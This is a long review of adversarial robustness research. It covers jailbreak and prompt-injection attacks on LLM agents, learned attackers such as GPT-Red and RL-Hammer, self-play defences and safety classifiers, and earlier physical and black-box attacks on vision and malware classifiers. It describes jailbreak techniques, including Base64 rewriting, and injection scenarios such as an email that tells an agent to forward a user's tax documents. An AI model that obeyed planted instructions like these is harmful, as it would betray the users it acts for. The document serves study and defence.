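In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) moved the attack deeper into the model, to its activations, which are the numbers it computes between its layers. They suspected that ordinary safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them. Activations represent more abstract ideas than embeddings do, so attacking them might bring out the hidden abilities and let training remove them.

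If f turns the prompt into activations and g turns those into an answer, the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer)

and training then adjusts the parameters to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), safe answer). The attack uses PGD on four layers at once, with a separate Euclidean budget for each. The full method also attacks the embeddings. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta:

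| Measure | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Score on a general-knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Much of the improvement came from refusal training, which uses no attacks. The attack success rates may also be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the answers their automatic judge marked as harmful were not harmful.

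The method took nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The gap between the two methods was much smaller in chip-hours, about 36-fold, because GCG can test many prompts in parallel. A Llama 2 model trained with R2D2 still answered 93.8% of harmless requests, so training on optimised prompts does not inevitably lower the rate to the 42.5% measured on the Zephyr-type model.

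### People in longer conversations

All these tests used automated attacks, most of which send a single message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to hold conversations with defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per behaviour, and up to three could try. The automated figure counts a behaviour as broken if any of six attacks succeeded:

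| Defence | Automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| RR, which disrupts activations linked to harmful text | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse partway through an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The comparison favours the human testers in some ways, since they had several turns and their labour was far more expensive. But they had no access to the models' internals, which some of the automated attacks used, and a real attacker could spend longer than 30 minutes. Li and colleagues left out R2D2 because it trains against one particular attack.

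Some testers also complained about refusals. One reported that the model with latent adversarial training sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one. A test that sends each harmless question in a separate conversation would miss this.

### Model size

Larger models aren't reliably harder to attack, even though they are better at most tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training matters more than size.

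Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of model sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly using models trained to classify text. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time, but it fooled a model with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

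Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size tested. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each example took more computation to generate and train on. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through. No model was reliably robust when the text came at the beginning.

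The attacker had the advantage at every model size studied. When the developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling the computation used for the attack. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the upper hand if the trend continues. Their suggestion extrapolates a long way from results on classifiers and three attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computation a successful jailbreak takes, still finds that the benefit of size varies with the type of attack.

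### Separate safety classifiers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls adversarial training the basic defence against jailbreaks but accepts that total robustness may be impossible. Developers therefore also use separate classifiers to check prompts or answers, much as Ziegler's group did with stories. A classifier can be strict without changing how the main model writes, but a jailbroken model may get its answer past the classifier by encoding it.

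These classifiers need adversarial training too. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that, in a test, LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts, but 50%, 20% and 12% under three kinds of jailbreak absent from its training. The last jailbreak only rewrote the prompt in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trains classifiers on prompts and answers written by language models, including jailbreaks from automated red-teaming. Bad examples can make a classifier worse, so the paper advises checking that each generated jailbreak draws a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. It also recommends using harmless examples that are clearly harmless, because the labels on borderline ones would be unreliable.

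*DARWIN* (2026) also adapts the training examples to the classifier as it learns. An attacking system rewrites each training prompt, checks whether the current classifier gets it wrong, and tries again up to a fixed limit. The classifier then trains on the result. The attacker disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so the classifier can't succeed by treating every strange format as a threat. A similar shortcut had led R2D2 to refuse a request for a story.

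## Training AI agents to resist prompt injection, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a programmer's terminal. It reads text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to summarise unread emails, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to the sender. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the documents without having to break into any system.

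A jailbreak normally comes from a user who wants the forbidden answer, but the user is usually the victim of a prompt injection. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps less against prompt injection, because a request such as forwarding a document is ordinary when the right person makes it, so the agent has to work out who gave the instruction.

In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed teaching models an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and both above anything a tool returns. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. An injection is direct if it arrives in the chat and tries to override a higher-ranked instruction, and indirect if it arrives in outside material such as a web page or email.

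Attackers have begun planting injections on the public web. Google scanned successive versions of a large web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that the excellent test results of most early defences against prompt injection were poor evidence of security. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested their defences with either a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack that used little computation.

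Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and set no tight limit on computation:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
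| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | above 80% (the model's accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

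The figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Some attacks also used information that an outsider might lack, such as a detector's confidence score.

On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks with fixed injections, only 2% of attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign, but an adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues raised this to 96%. MetaSecAlign's designers had trained the model on injections prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on images, where training on weak or precomputed examples also failed. They argue that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used.

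They also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69%. Hundreds of people could try each scenario, so the result is weak evidence of how one person would compare with one program. But it shows that the automated search missed working attacks.

### Attackers that learn

To train on fresh attacks, developers need to generate them in bulk. The gradient search used for jailbreaks is poorly suited to this because it usually needs access to the model's internals, takes many queries for each prompt, and often produces text that fails against other models. Developers can instead use a learned attacker, a second language model that writes injections in ordinary text and improves with training.

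The attacker learns by reinforcement learning. It tries various outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. This method doesn't require computing gradients through the model under attack. Training on one task can also help the attacker on the next, whereas a gradient search starts over with every prompt.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, a tool for testing defences. An attacker that never succeeds has no rewards to learn from, so RL-Hammer trains against an undefended model as well as a defended one.

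In self-play, the defender learns at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe OpenAI's version. One round works as follows:

1. The system picks an ordinary task, a place where outside text enters it, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it. It then submits a final version.
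3. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't control. Such an attack earns nothing.
4. The defender continues its task from the point where it reads the injection.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Both models are then updated.

The attacker gets considerable help in step 2. It can make a limited number of trial runs and sometimes sees the defender's full record of reasoning and actions, which a real attacker would seldom see.

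The defender's reward has to depend on whether the agent finishes the user's task. Suppose one agent stops work whenever it reads anything suspicious, while another ignores injections and finishes the task 95% of the time but is hijacked the other 5%. If each resisted attack earns 1 point, the first agent averages 1.00 and the second 0.95, so training favours stopping. If the agent must also finish the task to earn the point, the averages are 0 and 0.95. Without this condition, training would also make the agent easy to disrupt, since an attacker could stop it by putting any suspicious sentence on a web page.

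### What a zero-sum game would guarantee

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical argument for self-play in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Their method, Self-RedTeam, addresses jailbreaks, but the argument is relevant to any contest between a learned attacker and defender.

The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers it, and a judge model rates the answer from −1 to 1. A harmful answer gets a negative rating, a bare refusal gets zero, and a safe, useful answer gets a positive rating. The defender tries to raise the rating and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

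Now suppose the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Let v be the average rating there. The defender could always switch to refusing everything and get zero, so v can't be below zero. And if some prompt y produced a rating below v, the attacker would switch to it. For every possible prompt, therefore,

r(y, defender's answer) ≥ v ≥ 0

and the judge would rate every answer as safe.

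This conclusion is strong, but it holds only if training reaches the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues accept may be hard in practice. Work on linear classifiers had already shown that repeated rounds of attack and retraining can cycle without converging. The guarantee also covers only the judge's ratings, so it doesn't rule out harmful answers that the judge mistakes for safe ones.

The argument is weaker still because language models usually choose their words partly at random. For prompts that the attacker doesn't use at equilibrium, it limits only the average rating of the model's answers. If nine out of ten answers to such a prompt are rated 1 and the tenth is rated −1, the average is 0.8, which satisfies the inequality even though 10% of the answers are harmful.

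The game that Liu and colleagues actually trained on has a more detailed reward, because a defender that refused everything would be useless. The attacker disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and the defender earns points both for avoiding harm and for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1 point, the rewards are:

| Request | Defender's response | Avoiding harm | Refusing correctly | Total |
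|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives a safe answer without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Answers safely | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of each total, plus a separate reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, so the game is no longer exactly zero-sum. OpenAI's game for agents isn't exactly zero-sum either, because neither side achieves its goal if the defender gives up on its task without being hijacked.

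The experimental results are better evidence for self-play than the theorem is. Attackers trained against a changing defender produced attacks that were 21.8% more varied, measured by differences in sentence meaning, than those of attackers trained against a fixed one. Defenders trained by self-play were also more robust than those trained against fixed attackers, by 65.5% on one jailbreak benchmark. In OpenAI's controlled experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker also improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

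### OpenAI's browser agent

In December 2025 OpenAI applied a learned attacker to the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. The agent can click and type on web pages much as its user can, so a hijacked agent could send emails, move money or delete files. The attacker could test an injection in a simulator and receive the agent's full reasoning before producing a final version. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, and it hoped the extra information would keep its attacker ahead of external ones.

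The attacker found a class of injections that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent on the new attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and released the retrained model to all Atlas users.

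The announcement gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online fraud and says it is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI published much more detail about the successor to this work. *GPT-Red*, a July 2026 announcement, describes an attacker trained with about as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs, the later training that turns a base model into a product. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it to attack agents that browse the web, read email, call software functions and write code.

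The attacker faced many defenders at once. In early runs with only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using defenders with different strengths encouraged it to target each one's weaknesses. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which participants had tried to hijack agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Part of this gap comes from GPT-Red's ability to test attacks on the defender first. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack, and much better when it could run such tests. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds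 of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to several previous models. These are the results for GPT-5.6:

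| Test | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.05% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | below 4% |
| Injections written by people in the 2025 competition | 0% |
| Difficult attacks, datasets and task types withheld from training | from 11% to just under 50% |

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities did not suffer and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI tested the model alone, so a product with further safeguards should do better.

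### Other attackers

The 0.05% failure rate measures GPT-5.6 against the attacker that helped train it, which can be misleading. Image classifiers trained on one-step adversarial examples resisted one-step attacks but had no protection against PGD. GPT-Red is a far more varied attacker than a single gradient step, and GPT-5.6's robustness extends beyond the examples it trained on. But the last row of the table shows that the model was much less robust when the attacks or tasks were less familiar.

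The test in that row is deliberately hard. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld from training one dataset from each general type of task, and all tasks in which the agent writes code. These precautions are sensible, but most of the attacks still came from GPT-Red, so the results are better evidence of how well the model resists attacks in new situations than of how well it resists new attackers.

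The attacks written by people are independent of GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. But people wrote them for a 2025 competition, months before GPT-5.6 existed, and could not adjust them when they failed. MetaSecAlign had also done well against a fixed set of attacks. A more convincing test would give skilled people, or an attacker from another laboratory, time to develop attacks against GPT-5.6.

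Training with GPT-Red also differs from PGD training on images, which generates each attack against the current version of the model. GPT-Red had finished its own training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6. It could still revise an attack after a failed attempt, but it was not being retrained to exploit GPT-5.6's weaknesses. OpenAI plans to train a stronger attacker for each new generation of models.

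The next generation, GPT-6, scored higher. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's October 2026 safety documentation, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on a test of the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% on indirect injections. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80%. These tests again used the GPT-Red method. OpenAI noted that its more capable models sometimes mistook obstacles in other safety tests for prompt injections, which may be a form of false alarm.

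A low average failure rate can also hide a substantial risk, since an attacker needs only one success. At a failure rate of 2.87%, 24 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one hijacking. At 0.05%, a thousand independent attempts would give a 39% chance. Real attempts, however, are not independent. If the failures are concentrated in a few unusual situations, most attackers will never find one, but an attacker who does can use it repeatedly.

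There is still little independent evidence on the newest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks, reports successful attacks on models from every leading developer. PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in finding them, though a working attack is evidence regardless of who finds it. If the claim about Gemini is right, other benchmarks' designers could easily have concluded that the model was immune.

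### Many attacks, few techniques

If robustness extends mainly to attacks like those in training, the variety of the training attacks should matter more than their number. Researchers at Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang in China and KTH in Sweden tested this in a November 2026 study, reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). They ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

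| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks in which an attack succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijacking rate after retraining, under the worst of three new attacks | 47.5% | 27.5% |

Training on attacks from the tool that found more of them produced the weaker defence. Those attacks covered about twice as many practice tasks (385 against 187), so too little variety in the tasks can't explain the result. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to repetition. Once a tool finds a technique that works, it tends to reuse it with new wording across tasks, and a model retrained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist only a few techniques.

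Both tools had a safeguard against repetition, but it measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had reported that their tool satisfied the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers used their own measure of technique and found that both collections gained few new techniques after the early part of training.

The final test used only 40 tasks, so the rates correspond to 19 hijackings and 11. If the two sets of results were independent, two equally robust models would differ by at least eight tasks about one time in ten. The researchers also chose these tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are much higher than they would be on typical tasks. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Still, the study is better evidence that counting attacks is misleading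 than of how much variety helps.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks from AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise an injection about 250 times still hijacked the agents on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of tasks when nobody was attacking, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%, so its added safety did not come from abandoning tasks. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and what the agent learns to do, these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of attacks.

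*AutoPI* (2026) takes a similar approach and counts the distinct ways of building an injection that an attacker can make work. It points out that leading developers judge variety by inspection or draw on unpublished lists of strategies, so nobody can compare their attackers on this measure. OpenAI's evidence for GPT-Red's variety rests partly on such judgments or lists. The experiment with nine defenders is more informative because it tested for differences in how the attacks behaved rather than how they read.

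### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training makes hijacking less likely, but developers can also limit the damage when it fails by restricting what the agent can do. The security company Forcepoint, quoted by Help Net Security, says that a browser assistant that can only summarise pages is a low risk, while an agent that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a valuable target.

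OpenAI uses some restrictions of this kind in Atlas. The agent should ask the user to confirm important actions such as making a purchase or sending an email, and users can run it without being logged in to their accounts. OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions, because a request to take "whatever action is needed" makes it easier for an injection to influence the agent. These measures depend partly on the user, who has to notice when a confirmation request is wrong.

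Systems such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent instead use ordinary software, placed between the agent and its tools, to check each action against fixed rules before it happens. Some of these systems label every piece of data with its origin. In the example of the tax documents, a rule might allow the agent to send files only to addresses that the user supplied. If the hijacked agent tried to forward the documents, the software would block the action because the address came from an email. Rewording the injection wouldn't help the attacker, because the software doesn't interpret it.

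Several systems of this kind reportedly stop nearly all attacks on AgentDojo. These results call for some caution because MetaSecAlign's 2% came from the same benchmark. Persuasive text can't override a fixed rule as it can a model's judgment, but an adaptive attacker could look for actions the rules don't cover.

Strict rules also block legitimate work. For example, a user may ask the agent to send a report to everyone who requested it by email, which requires the agent to use addresses found in those emails. Looser rules would allow this but would also let some attacks through.

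The rules also cannot catch harm done through a permitted action. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the payment is authorised, but the account number has to come from the invoice, which an attacker may have altered. An attacker can also trick an agent that only summarises documents into giving a false summary, without the agent doing anything forbidden. In such cases, protection still depends largely on the model's ability to recognise that something is wrong, which adversarial training tries to improve.

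## From demonstrated attacks to security standards and law, 2016 to 2026

Attacks such as FGSM and PGD assume that the attacker can edit an image file, but someone who wants to fool a security camera or a car can only change what the camera sees. From 2016, researchers attacked physical objects, commercial machine-learning services and an antivirus product, and companies and governments later drew up guidance and laws on securing AI. There is good evidence that the attacks led to some of these rules, but little evidence for others beyond the order of events.

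### Printed glasses

Printing ruins most small perturbations. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, fooled face-recognition networks by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7, but printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9. They therefore confined the changes to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture, and let the colours of the frames change as much as necessary. To impersonate a person t, they looked for the pattern δ that solved

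minimise Σ L(x + δ, t) + κ₁ TV(δ) + κ₂ NPS(δ)

The sum runs over a set of photographs of the wearer, so the same frames still work after a small movement of the head. TV, the total variation, is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and cameras record such differences poorly. NPS, the non-printability score, is high for colours that the printer can't reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two terms. Someone who only wants to avoid recognition maximises the loss for their own identity instead.

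A pair of the eyeglass frames cost about 22 cents to print. Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of a camera and attacked two networks whose parameters they knew. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network's confidence passed a threshold that a careful operator might set.

| People the network knew | Wearer | Avoided recognition | Person impersonated | Success | Success with threshold |
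|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | B | 97.22% | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | C | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Avoiding recognition was much easier than impersonating a chosen person. Wearer C needed larger frames to fool the smaller network, perhaps because C was the only person in its training photographs who wore glasses.

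The conditions favored the attackers, who stood at a fixed distance with neutral expressions in a room without outside windows. Nobody tested whether a bystander would have noticed the frames. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, without knowing its internals. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, taking between 25 and 134 queries on average, but for these they edited image files rather than printing frames.

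### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, extended the method to road signs, which a car sees from many distances and angles. They averaged the loss over photographs taken from different positions and over artificially cropped and brightened copies. They also restricted the perturbation to a few patches, which they placed by computing a perturbation for the whole sign and finding where it was concentrated. The resulting black and white stickers looked like graffiti.

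One network read a real stop sign with the stickers on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 positions tested, 5 to 40 feet away. The researchers then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of the classified frames. Stickers designed for a second network made it read a stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of video frames.

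Eykholt and colleagues built both networks themselves and knew their parameters; neither network came from a car. They also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they instead cropped the pictures partly at random, the two networks gave the intended wrong answer only 70% and 60% of the time on average, though they still misread the sign in at least 90% of cases.

A car would also need a detector to find the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that such signs could fool detectors. Eykholt's group answered that an improved version of their attack had fooled YOLO, a widely used detector. The experiments therefore showed that stickers can fool a sign classifier on a real road, but not that they would make a self-driving car fail to stop at a junction.

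### Attacks on hosted models

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes an attack on a network that the researchers could reach only through the internet. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company whose service trained a network on them automatically and returned nothing but its answers. Then they took the attacker's side, starting with 150 other digits:

1. Ask MetaMind's network to label the images, and train a substitute network on the answers.
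2. Move each image a small step in a direction that changes the substitute's score for its label, x + λ sign(∇ₓF(x)), and add the new images to the set.
3. Repeat, which doubles the number of images each time.

Random noise had not worked as a source of new images. The second step picks images close to where the substitute's answer changes, which reveal the most about where the boundaries of MetaMind's network lie.

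After six rounds, the substitute classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made with it at ε = 0.3. The researchers repeated the attack starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. That substitute was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's network still misclassified 78.72% of its examples. An attacker therefore doesn't need the training data or an accurate copy of the model.

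These results, like those on Amazon's and Google's services, came from models that the researchers had created in their own accounts and that nobody relied on. The companies ran the software, so the results are often described as attacks on commercial systems, but this is only partly true. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out the difference between attacking such models and attacking a company's own. Its target was Google's Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own data and sold ready to use.

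### An antivirus product

In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight announced a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. Skylight had found that the product was biased towards files associated with a certain video game. Adding text strings from the game to the end of a malicious file was often enough to get it past the product, and the file still ran as before. Spammers had been adding innocent words to their messages to get past filters about fifteen years earlier.

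Accounts of the success rate differ. In the AI Incident Database, Skylight describes the bypass as working on close to 90% of 384 malicious files, while SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports over 83%. Cylance measured 50% in internal tests and denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. Skylight had published without giving Cylance time to prepare a fix. Within three days, Cylance had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

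In its official vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), CERT/CC doubted that this would be enough. It predicted that the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave room for tampering, because attacks had deceived similar networks in face recognition and self-driving cars. It advised makers of security products to keep their older detection methods and to test their models with CleverHans, Foolbox or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, three software packages that generate adversarial examples. A day later, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, directed administrators to the notice. CERT/CC's notice clearly links academic attacks to official advice, though it recommended testing models, not training them adversarially.

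### Whether real attackers work this way

The sharpest criticism of research on small perturbations came from within the field. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, included Ian Goodfellow, one of the inventors of FGSM. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a real case of each kind:

| What the attacker may submit | Real or plausible case |
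|---|---|
| A given item, with changes no person could detect | None found |
| A given item, with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look or sound suspicious | A command to a voice assistant hidden in a television advertisement |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam or working malware |
| Anything at all | An object that unlocks a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition |

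More than fifty papers on defences had assumed roughly the same attacker, one who receives a random image and may change it only within a fixed limit, measured by a norm. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service whose attackers were restricted in this way. For example, someone streaming a pirated match can add an odd border to the picture because viewers won't mind it, and a malware author can rewrite the whole program.

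"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) was most critical of the scenario in which an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works every time. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. The paper doubted that anyone should want a defence that resists tiny changes but makes a classifier worse at reading ordinary signs. This objection applies to adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

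The glasses fare a little better. Sharif and colleagues had in mind people who want an innocent explanation if someone stops them, and glasses provide one. If a guard stands beside the camera, though, a good mask would work better because it fools both. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a banned person might try to slip past automated cameras. They object only that such a person could choose any disguise, so limiting the attacker to small pixel changes doesn't describe the problem.

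To find out what attackers actually do, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. The database does describe the Cylance bypass, but that was a security company's demonstration. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep-learning model that had been unsure about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a sample of 100 that might have been designed to evade the detector, the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

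However, the sample is limited because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A well-made adversarial example would leave the detector confidently wrong, so it would never have reached the analysts. Biggio and colleagues had recommended in 2013 that attackers aim for such confident errors. Apruzzese and colleagues left open whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

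Their evidence about costs is more convincing. In a 2021 contest to get past phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an algorithm. The third-placed team was the first to finish and the winners were the last, so an attacker who cared more about time than queries would have preferred the third-placed team's approach. But of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money and none counted human effort.

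Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that a model is usually one part of a larger system. Each layer of Facebook's spam filter combines machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers block the mass querying that many black-box attacks need. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about intrusion-detection software for networks, which outsiders normally can't query at all, and repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

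The best reply is that gradients only speed up the search for an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacks its target with GCG, the gradient-guided search also used to find jailbreaks. An attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best one at each step. This takes more attempts but is the same kind of step-by-step search, so a gradient attack gives the defender a quick estimate of what a patient attacker might find.

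This justifies using gradient attacks as a test, but it doesn't justify the small budgets, because a real attacker searching at random would not stay within 8/255 either. Carlini and colleagues defend those budgets by arguing that a model which fails against tiny changes will fail against larger ones, which is also an argument about testing. The criticism matters more for adversarial training, because a network learns to resist mainly the kinds of change it trains on.

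People who attack AI systems professionally largely side with the critics. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's testers, reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One vision-language model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the testers wrote the same requests on a picture. The testers also observe that jailbreaks written by people circulate on internet forums far more widely than the strings GCG produces. Learned attackers such as GPT-Red now write ordinary text, which is much closer to what real attackers send.

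### Red teams and an industry survey

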